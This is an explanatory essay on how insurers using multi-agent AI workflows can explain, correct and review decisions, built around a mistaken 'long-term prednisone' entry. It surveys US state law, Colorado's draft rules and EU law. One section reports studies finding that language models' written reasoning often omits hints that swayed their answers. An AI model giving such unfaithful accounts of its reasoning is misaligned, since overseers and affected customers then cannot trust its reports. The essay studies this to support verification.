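The Fair Credit Reporting Act is a federal law on companies that compile reports about consumers. It applies when an insurer refuses cover, charges more or ends a policy because of such a report, even in small part. According to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, the insurer must name the company that supplied the report, state that this company didn't make the decision, and tell the customer that she can dispute errors and get a free copy of the report within 60 days.

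An insurer can easily breach this duty when several agents share the work. The agent that gathers data buys the prescription history, but the agent that writes the letter receives only the result and the reasons for it. The letter will omit the source unless the workflow passes that on too. In a case brought by the FTC, each violation can cost up to $4,983, or nearly $5 million for 1,000 applicants.

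Even a notice that met every legal requirement wouldn't help the prednisone applicant much. In 2007 the FTC treated two sellers of prescription histories as consumer reporting agencies, so the notice would direct her to the prescription database, which correctly shows that she bought the drug once. The notice wouldn't have to mention her clinic's records, which the agent misread, or explain the price.

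State laws on "adverse underwriting decisions" partly fill this gap. California's definition, according to the text on FindLaw, includes an offer of life insurance at higher than standard rates, so the $1,200 offer would count even though the insurer accepted the applicant. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Reasons for adverse underwriting decisions* (2023) lets an insurer either give its specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant that she may request them, which some applicants will never do.

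The 1989 Minnesota statute *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions* contains a rule that suits AI agents well. When the reason for a decision comes from health records, the insurer may refer the applicant to the date, page and line of the record instead of stating the reason. If her doctor has told her about the condition and she still can't work out the reason, the insurer must state it. In this case, the insurer would have to cite the page that lists the drug, the dose and the start date. The applicant, who knows she took the drug for ten days, would see that the page gives no duration.

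Car and home insurance customers may get an explanation when their policy changes. In 2023, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an organisation of state lawmakers, adopted a model act on these explanations, which binds nobody until a state enacts it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NCOIL Adopts Insurance Underwriting Transparency Model Act* (2023), it covers changes such as a premium increase of more than 10%. If an agent misread a clay tile roof as shingle at renewal and the premium rose from $1,296 to $1,440, the 11.1% increase would require a notice, but a 9% increase caused by a similar mistake would not.

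The NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices requires a prompt, reasonable and accurate explanation of a denial. California's claims regulations go further by requiring an insurer that rejects any part of a claim to list every basis for doing so, with the facts and policy terms behind each one, and to itemise any deduction for wear. That detail would help a homeowner whose roof a data broker listed as 15 years old instead of ten. She could spot the mistake in a letter stating "we deducted $15,000 because your roof is 15 years old", but not in one stating only "we paid the actual cash value".

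### Colorado's notice and its draft rules

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires a notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language, and explain the person's rights. It must also offer a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. Most insurers won't have to send this notice because of the exemption described earlier, but the insurance commissioner could copy the requirements into insurance rules.

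The Act doesn't explicitly require reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft of 11 August, would add them:

- Reasons: the notice gives the principal reasons specifically. "Internal standards or policies" is too vague.
- Inferences: if a principal reason rests on an inference, the notice identifies the inference and the data behind it.
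- Scores: if a principal reason rests on a score, the notice gives the score and the data behind it.
- Missing information: if incomplete data led to the outcome, the notice says what else the system would need.

A company also breaches the draft rules if it can't explain how the system influenced the decision or can't accurately give the principal reasons. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* that a tool becomes unusable for employment decisions if its vendor can't supply those reasons. The same would be true of an insurance tool the rules covered.

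The inference rule helps the prednisone applicant most, because "long-term" was an inference. Without that rule, the draft would require little explanation from the insurer, since one of its examples accepts "health condition information" as a specific enough reason. From that phrase she would learn only that the price had something to do with her health, which she could have guessed.

In the draft's insurance example, a system denies a home insurance claim because of the customer's past claims and inferences about future claims based on where they live, and the sample notice lists both reasons. These are odd reasons to deny a claim, because neither shows that the policy excludes the loss. The draft warns that its examples don't imply that the reasons are lawful, which matters here because a notice can be complete and still describe an improper denial.

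In a comment to the department, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, distinguished the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, according to Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026). Thornhill's example is a job applicant rejected for having four recorded months of relevant experience when the employer required twelve. An applicant who is told this can dispute the record or the way the employer applied its rule, but one who is told only "employment information" cannot. In the life insurance case, the factor is the "long-term" entry, and the reason for acting on it is the insurer's rule that long-term steroid users pay 50% more. The applicant needs to know both because she might have a good argument against either.

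### The EU: Dun & Bradstreet and Article 86

EU law gives people two separate rights to an explanation. One is in Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions covered by Article 22. The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. She asked how the check worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't told her enough. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

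The Court answered that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An insurer therefore couldn't comply by sending the prednisone applicant its scoring formula or a printout of what each of the workflow's seven parts did. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The insurer could do that in one sentence by telling the applicant that the price would have been $800 with a ten-day course.

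Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human made the final decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when an underwriter is involved enough in a decision that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

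Article 86 covers life and health insurance pricing but not the hail claim, because claims and home insurance aren't on the high-risk list. It sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't define "main elements", which an insurer could read as "your health and age". It's also unclear when the right takes effect. The 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the postponement may not apply to it. An insurer could still argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

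The laws differ most in whether they would lead the applicant to the mistake:

| Law | What the insurer must give her | Would it expose the "long-term" entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The name of the company that supplied a report | No; the prescription history is correct |
| Minnesota's statute | The specific reason, or the date, page and line of the health record | Probably, because the page gives no duration |
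| Colorado's draft rules, if they applied | Principal reasons, inferences and scores | Yes, if the insurer knows that the entry was an inference |
| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, the procedure actually applied to her data | Probably, if the answer explains what would have changed the price |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Depends on how much detail "main elements" requires |

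### Building the explanation from an action log

An insurer can meet the stricter of these rules only if its action log connects each conclusion to the document it came from. The log for the prednisone case might look like this:

| Part | Input | Output | Detail that matters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader, version 3.1 | 80 pages of records | "Prednisone, long-term" | Source is page 12; no duration on that page |
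| Data gatherer | Query to a prescription database | "Prednisone confirmed" | The database returned one purchase |
| Risk scorer, version 2.4 | File entries | 150% of standard risk | Steroid entry raised the score |
| Pricing step | Score, age and sum insured | $1,200 | $800 × 1.5 |
| Checking agent, version 1.7 | File entries, score and premium | "Approved" | It did not receive the medical records |
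| Underwriter | Summary and score | Approved with no edits | Summary open for 40 seconds; records not opened |

The final column lists information that most logs would lack. Ordinary software logs record that a step ran and whether it succeeded. An explanation also needs the source page for each entry, a note of whether the agent copied or inferred that entry, and the exact text that one agent passed to the next. The recorded version should identify both the supplier's dated model and the insurer's own instructions, because a change to either can alter the output.

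The log should also record what people did. If an underwriter changed "long-term" to "ten days", it should include the old value, the new one, the underwriter's name and the evidence they used. If nobody opened the records, the insurer shouldn't tell the customer that an underwriter reviewed her case without also saying what the underwriter read.

Storing the logs costs little, since 50,000 applications at one megabyte each take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Privacy is a bigger difficulty because the logs contain medical details, and the insurer has to restrict who can read them. Colorado's Act requires both developers and deployers to keep their records for at least three years.

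A log is also less trustworthy if the company that keeps it can edit it, and an insurer facing a lawsuit could be tempted to do so. The insurer can make edits detectable by storing with each entry a code computed from that entry and the previous code. Anyone who changes an entry must then recompute its code and every later one. Someone outside the company must hold a copy of the latest code, or the insurer could recompute the whole series undetected.

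From the log, the insurer could write this explanation:

> We have offered you $500,000 of life cover for $1,200 a year. The standard price at your age is $800, but our file describes you as a long-term user of prednisone, a steroid. Software made that entry from page 12 of your medical records, which gives the drug, the dose and the start date, but not how long you took it. The software assumed that the treatment was long-term. A prescription database shows one purchase. Our scoring model then rated your risk of death at 150% of the standard rate. An underwriter approved the price after reading a summary, not your medical records. If you took prednisone for only ten days, the price would be $800. Please tell us if our file is wrong.

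Anyone who read a draft of this letter would see that the surcharge is based on a guess and would check the records before sending it. That is a good reason to write the explanation before making the offer. An insurer could require a person to check every principal reason that the log marks as an inference, which would catch this mistake without anyone having to review all eighty pages.

### What the last agent leaves out

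The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the letter writer for one. It would write something like "Your premium reflects your ongoing steroid treatment, which our underwriting guidelines associate with higher risk." This sentence is fluent and matches everything the letter writer received, but it leaves out that software guessed how long the treatment lasted, that the database showed one purchase, and that the underwriter never opened the records.

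Asking the checking agent instead would only confirm that the premium follows from the score. The risk scorer's output would correctly identify the steroid entry as the cause of the surcharge, but the scorer takes that entry as given. Only comparing the document reader's log entry with page 12 shows that the record didn't support the steroid entry.

A letter that mentions steroids at least gives the applicant a clue. Suppose the document reader had overlooked a normal heart test, and the scorer had charged more because it received no recent result. The letter writer might give the reason as "cardiac risk factors". The applicant would not know that the insurer already had the result that would have lowered her price.

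### Contribution scores for the pricing model

When several factors affect a price, the insurer also has to decide which ones were the principal reasons. Contribution scores divide the difference between a customer's price and a standard price among the factors. The best-known are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. Lundberg and Lee popularised their use for explaining prediction models in 2017. For a model with n factors, the value for factor i is:

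φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set. v(S) is the price when the factors in S have the customer's values and all the others have standard values. The result is the average change in price from adding factor i, taken over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

Suppose another applicant, whose standard premium is $600, really does take steroids long-term, which multiplies the premium by 1.5. High blood pressure multiplies it by 1.2 and a speeding conviction by 1.1, so the price is $1,188. The three factors have to account for the extra $588:

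| Order in which the factors are added | Steroids | Blood pressure | Speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids, blood pressure, speeding | $300 | $180 | $108 |
| Steroids, speeding, blood pressure | $300 | $198 | $90 |
| Blood pressure, steroids, speeding | $360 | $120 | $108 |
| Blood pressure, speeding, steroids | $396 | $120 | $72 |
| Speeding, steroids, blood pressure | $330 | $198 | $60 |
| Speeding, blood pressure, steroids | $396 | $132 | $60 |
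| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$347** | **$158** | **$83** |

The averages add up to exactly $588 and give a defensible ranking of the reasons, but they don't show what the customer would save if a factor changed. Without the steroid treatment she would pay $792, which is $396 less, not the $347 average. She needs the $396 figure to decide whether to dispute the entry.

For a formula this simple, the insurer could just list the three multipliers. Shapley values are more useful for models whose factors interact in complicated ways, such as those that combine hundreds of decision trees. The values depend on the choice of "standard" customer, so the insurer should state which one it used. With many factors there are too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the values or uses a shortcut that works for particular kinds of model.

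Shapley values also can't reveal a wrong input. For the prednisone applicant, they would assign the whole $400 to long-term steroid treatment because the formula used that input, even though it was wrong about her health.

### Rerunning the chain with one change

An insurer can find out what drove the result of a whole workflow by changing one entry and rerunning the later steps. If replacing "long-term" with "ten days" lowers the premium from $1,200 to $800, the original entry caused the surcharge. The Court suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and most customers will find it easier to understand than a list of contribution scores.

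The insurer should change the earliest relevant entry and rerun every later step. Changing only the score would show that the score affects the price, which the insurer already knows. It should also repeat several times any step that uses a language model, because the model can give different answers to the same input.

To test where the entry came from, the insurer can also give the document reader the same eighty pages 20 times. If it writes "long-term" every time, the mistake is systematic and probably appears in other applicants' files. If it does so three times, the error is partly random. If it never does, the true rate of this error is probably below 14%, and the insurer should check whether the model, the instructions or the scanned pages have changed since the original run.

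Changing one entry at a time fails when either of two entries is enough to produce the same result. Suppose a clinic's list and a hospital letter both wrongly describe prednisone as a current medicine, and the scorer adds the surcharge if either does. Correcting only one of them leaves the price at $1,200, so neither seems to matter. Correcting both lowers it to $800. Shapley values handle this case better because they assign $200 of the difference to each entry. The insurer can also detect the effect by changing the underlying fact everywhere it appears.

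Calculating Shapley values for the agents themselves would be much harder to justify. Seven parts would require running 128 combinations, and it isn't clear what a workflow without its document reader would mean. Someone would have to choose a substitute, such as a human reader, and the scores would depend on that choice.

Reruns also have a time limit. Once a supplier retires the document reader's model, the insurer has only the log for that step. It can still rerun its own scoring and pricing steps if it kept the old versions.

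### When a model's stated reasons are wrong

If an insurer asks the document reader why it wrote "long-term", the model will write a new explanation after the fact. The explanation will probably be plausible, for example that the record contained no end date, but it may not be the real reason. Experiments show that even the reasons a model writes before it answers can be misleading.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A.

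Newer reasoning models do better on this kind of test but remain unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If a name or postcode influenced an agent in the same way, the agent's written reasoning would often leave it out, so an insurer that checked that reasoning for discrimination would often miss it.

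Researchers planted the hints in these experiments, so the results don't show how often stated reasons mislead in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions that arise without hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and found that models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a coherent argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that when a model had to work through a complicated hint to use it, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it.

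All of these models have since been replaced, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between the tests. Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task requires it, as when an agent calculates depreciation over several steps, than for quick judgements such as filling in a missing duration. An insurer can use an agent's stated reason as a lead, but should confirm it with a rerun before putting it in a letter.

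### Tracing a failure to one agent

Customers need to know which fact was wrong, but the insurer also needs to know which agent to fix. It could give the log to a language model and ask which agent made the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts had marked the responsible agent and step in each log. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

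The best method for finding the agent to blame was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time. At those rates, an insurer checking 100 complaints would blame the wrong agent about 46 times and miss the decisive step about 86 times. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it one step at a time worked better for finding the step. Even with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, the results weren't good enough for practical use.

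Later work has improved on this mainly by considering what would have happened if a step had gone differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model infer the cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict the result. It found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29% of the logs from systems that people had designed, up from 17% and 12%. *AgenTracer* (2025) trains a small model for the task, using failed runs replayed with corrections and successful runs with planted errors. That model beat much larger general-purpose ones by up to 18 percentage points. Stronger models have appeared since, but a tool that picks the wrong step about half the time is still not reliable enough to explain to a customer or a regulator what happened.

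Insurers have an easier job than these tests suggest. The systems in the study of 127 often handled open-ended tasks with long conversations among agents, while an underwriting workflow has a fixed order and a few entries that someone can compare with the original documents. In the prednisone case, a person who started with the medical records and checked each entry in turn would find the mistake at the first step.

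Even a correct tracing result can lead to the wrong remedy. The document reader made the decisive error by the study's definition. But an insurer that only replaced the document reader would still have a checking agent that never sees the medical records and an underwriter without time to read them.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that detailed explanations reveal how their models work. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the Colorado interim draft of 6 October would require deployers to provide a person's final score on request, and that competitors could use such scores to reverse-engineer a model. He would have deployers disclose only the categories of data behind the score.

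One customer's score reveals very little about the formula behind it. A formula with 40 multipliers and a base rate has 41 unknown numbers, so a competitor would need the scores and all relevant details of at least 41 suitably different customers to work them out. For car and home insurance, a competitor can already collect thousands of prices from online quotes, and many states publish at least part of the insurers' rate filings. The argument for withholding a score is stronger for a vendor whose score never appears in a public price. Even there, withholding it hurts the customer more than disclosing it hurts the vendor, because a customer who doesn't know she was rated at 150% can't judge whether that rating is reasonable.

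Crenshaw's objection to naming every data source has more merit. The interim draft requires names, which assumes that a deployer knows where its vendors and their data brokers got their information. A small insurer may be unable to trace a roof's age back through three brokers. But the categories he proposes instead, such as "public records", wouldn't tell the homeowner whom to contact about her roof. Naming the company that directly supplied the data, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, would give her a place to start without burdening the insurer much.

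Colorado and the EU both allow companies some secrecy. Under Colorado's Act, a deployer may withhold a trade secret if it tells the consumer so, and only the attorney general can challenge that. In the EU, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's, according to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*. The CJEU also held that national law can't rule out access to trade secrets in every case, as an Austrian provision normally did. The EU's approach is better for customers because someone other than the company decides whether the secret is real.

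### Fraud detection

The case for secrecy is stronger when an explanation would help people cheat. If insurers told claimants that a fraud model flags invoices with round totals, dishonest claimants would stop submitting them. Colorado's Act has an exemption for fraud-prevention programmes, as described earlier, and California's claims regulations don't require an insurer to reveal that it is investigating a claim as suspected fraud.

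This secrecy harms honest claimants. In the earlier example of two towns, about 95 honest people in one and 190 in the other would wait longer for their money without knowing why.

Minnesota's underwriting law lets an insurer that reasonably suspects fraud or a material misstatement withhold the specific information that led to the suspicion. The insurer must tell the applicant that it has done so and that she can appeal to the insurance commissioner, who may examine the information and order the insurer to release it. This is a sensible compromise, and a similar rule for claims would protect the detection method and let an outsider check whether the suspicion had a basis.

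Insurers can also separate the flag from the reason for the denial. If a fraud agent flags the hail claim and an investigator then finds that the damage is old, the insurer can tell the homeowner what the investigator found, include the photographs, and keep the flag secret. If the investigator finds nothing, the insurer has only a score that it can't explain to the homeowner, which is not a good enough reason to refuse to pay for her roof.

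## Correcting and appealing a decision

Suppose the prednisone applicant accepts the $1,200 policy, then learns that her file describes her as a long-term steroid user. A one-page letter from her doctor would prove the mistake. Getting the premium down to $800 is harder. The insurer would have to correct the entry, recalculate everything it derived from it and refund what she overpaid, and few laws require all three steps.

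### What insurance law already offers

In some states she can start by asking for her file. California, Minnesota and New Jersey are among the states whose laws follow the NAIC's Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act, which dates from around 1980. Under the model, an insurer has 30 business days to show her the personal information it holds. It has the same time to correct an entry she disputes or explain why it won't. If it refuses, she can add a statement to the file. The model act doesn't expressly require the insurer to recalculate her premium. It also excludes information that an insurer collects for a claim, so the homeowner with the wrong roof age couldn't use it to correct the error.

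The model act does require the insurer to send corrections to the data company that supplied the wrong information, and to anyone the applicant names who may have received it in the past two years. This matters because many life insurers report medical findings in coded form to MIB, a database that other life insurers check when someone applies. If the insurer reported long-term steroid treatment, the next insurer could find it there. She can get her MIB report free once a year and dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

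Otherwise the customer depends on the insurer's goodwill. Life insurers often reconsider a surcharge when a customer sends new medical evidence. She can also cancel and apply elsewhere, but this gets more expensive as she ages.

### Colorado's right to correct a fact

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 goes further. After an adverse outcome, a consumer can ask to see and correct "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data, and can ask for human review. Most insurers are exempt from the Act, so an insurance applicant probably couldn't use these rights, but a modern correction law for insurance might include similar ones.

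The correction right doesn't cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so the applicant can't demand a correction of the 150% risk score. The term "long-term" should not count as an opinion, though the insurer might argue that it does because the document reader inferred it. It describes how long she took the drug, which is a matter of fact even if software guessed at it.

It makes sense to exclude scores from the right to correction, since a prediction of higher risk isn't false just because the person stays healthy, and any customer with a bad score would want a better one. But the right would be of little use if the insurer could correct a fact and leave the score unchanged. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (11 August 2026) addresses this by requiring the company to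 repeat the decision-making process with the corrected data when a consumer asks for reconsideration, and to send her the result.

The draft also makes the error easier to prove. If the company didn't get the data from the consumer and has no documents to support it, the consumer's statement that it is wrong is enough. Page 12 of the applicant's records gives no duration, so the insurer has nothing to support "long-term". A dishonest applicant could make the same claim, but the insurer could check the prescription history, and a false statement would let it contest the policy later.

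According to Crenshaw, the interim draft of 6 October would give the deployer 15 days to list every third party that holds the customer's data, with instructions for exercising rights against each. He objects that no company can trace every upstream supplier so quickly, and would limit the duty to the direct source and allow 45 days. That timing is reasonable for a small insurer, but the list would still leave the customer writing to several companies she has never heard of. Requiring vendors to help deployers with correction requests, an option the Colorado Department of Law asked about in August, would serve her better.

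### What counts as a human review

The Act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft lists seven factors for judging this, including the size of the harm, whether the company can reverse it, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The company has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes review is reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. A life insurance surcharge probably wouldn't qualify for that presumption, but the applicant would still have a strong case. Paying an underwriter $50 an hour to spend 40 minutes on the applicant's records costs about $33, and the applicant stands to lose $8,000 over 20 years.

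CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, argued that a right to have routine decisions reviewed would overwhelm companies and leave less time for people with serious complaints. Suppose a life insurer refuses or surcharges 10,000 applicants a year, and 12% ask for a review that takes an hour. The reviews would take 1,200 hours, less than one full-time job. If half asked, the insurer would need about three people. CCIA's argument is stronger for small price differences, but the Act already excludes those that don't materially affect access.

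The August draft sets these standards for the review:

- Independence: the reviewer didn't make the original decision and isn't a subordinate of whoever did, "whenever feasible".
- Knowledge: the reviewer understands the subject well enough for the seriousness of the outcome, and has training in the information that the system used.
- Authority: the reviewer can change the decision, and the company protects them from pressure by managers and from retaliation.
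- No automated help: automated decision-making technology (ADMT) may not assist in the review.
- Records: the company keeps the reviewer's name and training, timestamps, the evidence available and a written justification.

The records rule has a gap, because evidence can be available without anyone opening it. In a comment that Contestability published on the rules, Kerry Thornhill asks for records of what reviewers actually considered.

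Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. Companies must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The adopted text largely follows the lenient test for material influence, but adds the condition that the decision-maker had enough time for an independent review. Staney adds that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI.

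The ban on AI help stops an insurer from using the same document reader to check its own output. But an insurer could cite the Act's exclusion for summarising tools to argue that its reviewer may read an AI summary. Even then, the reviewer must consider the primary evidence. A sensible compromise would let software find every page that mentions prednisone and require the underwriter to read those pages. Once she has settled the facts, the scorer and the pricing step can recalculate the premium.

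One example in the August draft would allow insurers to review decisions too superficially. A shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the credit score was below the cut-off, without examining the underlying evidence. In the prednisone case, an insurer could likewise confirm that its scorer gives long-term steroid users 150% and stop there. But the draft also tells reviewers to choose the kind of review that could change the outcome, so an applicant who writes "I took this drug for ten days" is much better protected than one who only writes "please review my case".

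### Appeals in the EU and in American health insurance

The EU's GDPR treats correcting data and contesting a decision as separate rights. Article 16 lets the applicant correct inaccurate data even if a human underwriter made the decision. Unlike Colorado's Act, the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines apply that right to scores as well as to the facts behind them. Under Article 19, the insurer must also report the correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

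The right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) is narrower, because an insurer that adds a real review by an underwriter no longer has to offer it.

American health insurance has the strongest appeals system of the three, because an outsider can overrule the insurer:

| | Colorado's ADMT rules | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Most US private health plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can challenge | An adverse outcome that ADMT materially influenced | A decision that software made alone | A denied claim or treatment, however the insurer decided it |
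| Who reviews it | A trained person, independent where feasible | A person with authority to change the decision | Someone who didn't make the first decision and isn't a subordinate of whoever did |
| Time limit | 45 days | One month, which the company may extend by two | 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it, 72 hours if urgent |
| Who can overrule the company | Nobody in the review process; only the attorney general enforces the rules | A data protection authority or a court | An independent reviewer, on medical questions |

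A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to file again. Life insurance customers have no comparable automatic review. Many home policies let either side call for an appraisal when they disagree about the amount of a loss, but the homeowner must pay for an appraiser.

Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules on automated decisions, which don't cover insurance, require a business to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

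### Getting a correction to every agent

Suppose the insurer accepts that the applicant took prednisone for ten days. By then, the wrong entry has spread well beyond her file:

| Where | What is there | What the insurer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's file | "Prednisone, long-term" | Enter ten days and cite the doctor's letter |
| Risk scorer | 150% of standard risk | Recalculate |
| Pricing step | $1,200 | Recalculate, and refund $400 for each year she has paid |
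| Checking agent | "Approved" | Check again, this time against the medical records |
| Agents' stored memory | Notes such as "chronic steroid user" | Delete the notes and rebuild them from the corrected file |
| MIB and other recipients | A code or a copy of the entry | Send a correction |

Stored notes are the easiest to miss when correcting a record. A search for "prednisone" won't find a note containing only "chronic steroid user". If the customer asks for more cover five years later, an agent may retrieve the old note and apply the surcharge again.

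An insurer that updates each copy separately will often miss one. If there are six copies and each update works 95% of the time, all six will be right only about 74% of the time. It is safer to store the fact once and have every step read it from there. The insurer also needs a record of which entries each result depends on, so that when an entry changes, the software can mark every dependent result as out of date and block its use until the later steps have run again. Spreadsheets track dependencies in a similar way, so changing one cell updates every cell that depends on it.

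Several things can still go wrong:

- The document reader may read the same eighty pages again and make the same guess. A correction by a person should therefore override any later entry that software makes from the same page.
- A step that uses a language model may ignore the change, as models often did in *InsClaimBench*, so someone should compare the results before and after.
- A rerun could send a second letter or take a second payment. The insurer should run it as a draft, with no power to act until a person approves.
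- The insurer may have replaced its scorer since the sale. It should use the old version to work out what she should have paid, because a new version could change her price for reasons unrelated to prednisone.

A corrected fact can take much longer to affect the price of life insurance than the price of car insurance. A car insurer recalculates the price at each renewal, so a correction will usually take effect within a year. Many life policies fix the premium for 20 years. Unless the correction itself triggers a recalculation, the insurer could keep charging the wrong price until the policy ends, even though its records are right.

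An insurer can test all this before any customer needs it. It can put a false entry in a test file, run the workflow, correct the entry and then look for traces of the old value. After a real correction, it should search its action log for other files in which the document reader inferred a duration, because most of those customers will never complain.

### What appeal statistics can and can't show

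Most people who receive a denial don't appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 73 million in-network claims in 2023. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers reversed 44% of those appealed.

Medicare Advantage patients need approval before many treatments, and their appeals succeed more often. In 2023 the insurers received nearly 50 million requests and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they reconsidered. About 9.6% of all denials were therefore reversed on appeal.

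It is tempting to conclude that about 82% of all denials were wrong. But as with the 90% figure in the UnitedHealth complaint, the denials that nobody appealed could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every reversal corrects a real mistake and every upheld denial is right, the error rate must lie between:

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

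For Medicare Advantage, that range runs from 9.6% to 97.9%, which is too wide to be useful. For example, 1,500 of the 10,000 denials could be wrong, with 64% of the people wrongly denied appealing, compared with 2.5% of the others. Or 7,000 could be wrong, with appeal rates of 14% and 7%. Both cases produce about the same number of appeals and about the same reversal rate.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. A doctor may have left out a test result and sent it with the appeal, or the insurer may have given in because a fight would cost more than the treatment. Some upheld denials will also be wrong.

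Finding the error rate requires checking a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. The review found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. That is a serious error rate, but far below 82%. There seem to be no comparable national figures for life insurance underwriting.

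### Appeals written with AI

The best evidence on AI-written appeals concerns the quality of the letters. In 2024 Kendall Kiser and colleagues had four versions of OpenAI's models write appeals for 20 simulated patients whose insurers had refused radiotherapy. Three radiation oncologists judged the letters from the standard models clear and useful, but all the models were poor at citing real and relevant research. The study doesn't show how often such appeals succeed, because nobody sent the letters to an insurer. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones it tested.

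Evidence on outcomes comes from consumer finance, where Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were more likely to win relief from the company if they had probably been written with a language model. People who use AI may differ from other complainants in ways that affect the result, but Shin and Kim's experiments also found that AI editing made complaints more persuasive. Companies that sell AI-written health insurance appeals report high success rates, but they choose which cases to take.

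AI may matter more by making appeals easy. In the example with 1,500 wrong denials, suppose that 80% of the people wrongly denied now appeal, along with 15% of those correctly denied. About 1,200 people win instead of 956, but the reversal rate falls from 82% to 48%. An insurer could cite the lower rate as proof that its decisions had improved, even though they had not changed.

AI could help the prednisone applicant most by comparing the insurer's file with her medical records and finding the letter that gives the length of the course. She should check whatever it writes before sending it.

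### Regulators and courts

If the insurer refuses to change the price, she can complain to her state's insurance department for free. The department will normally forward the complaint to the insurer and require an answer, which may be enough to get a person to look at her records. It can act if the insurer broke a law or the terms of the policy, but it usually won't settle a medical dispute. Several similar complaints could lead to an examination of the insurer.

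Colorado's attorney general is unlikely to take up individual cases under the new Act. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act's first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The Act gives consumers no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged. The applicant would have trouble with a contract claim because the insurer is charging the $1,200 she agreed to pay. The homeowner has a much better contract claim because the policy promised $8,000 for the roof and the insurer paid $3,000. In the EU, the applicant could sue for compensation under the GDPR if the insurer's handling of her data broke the law and caused her harm.

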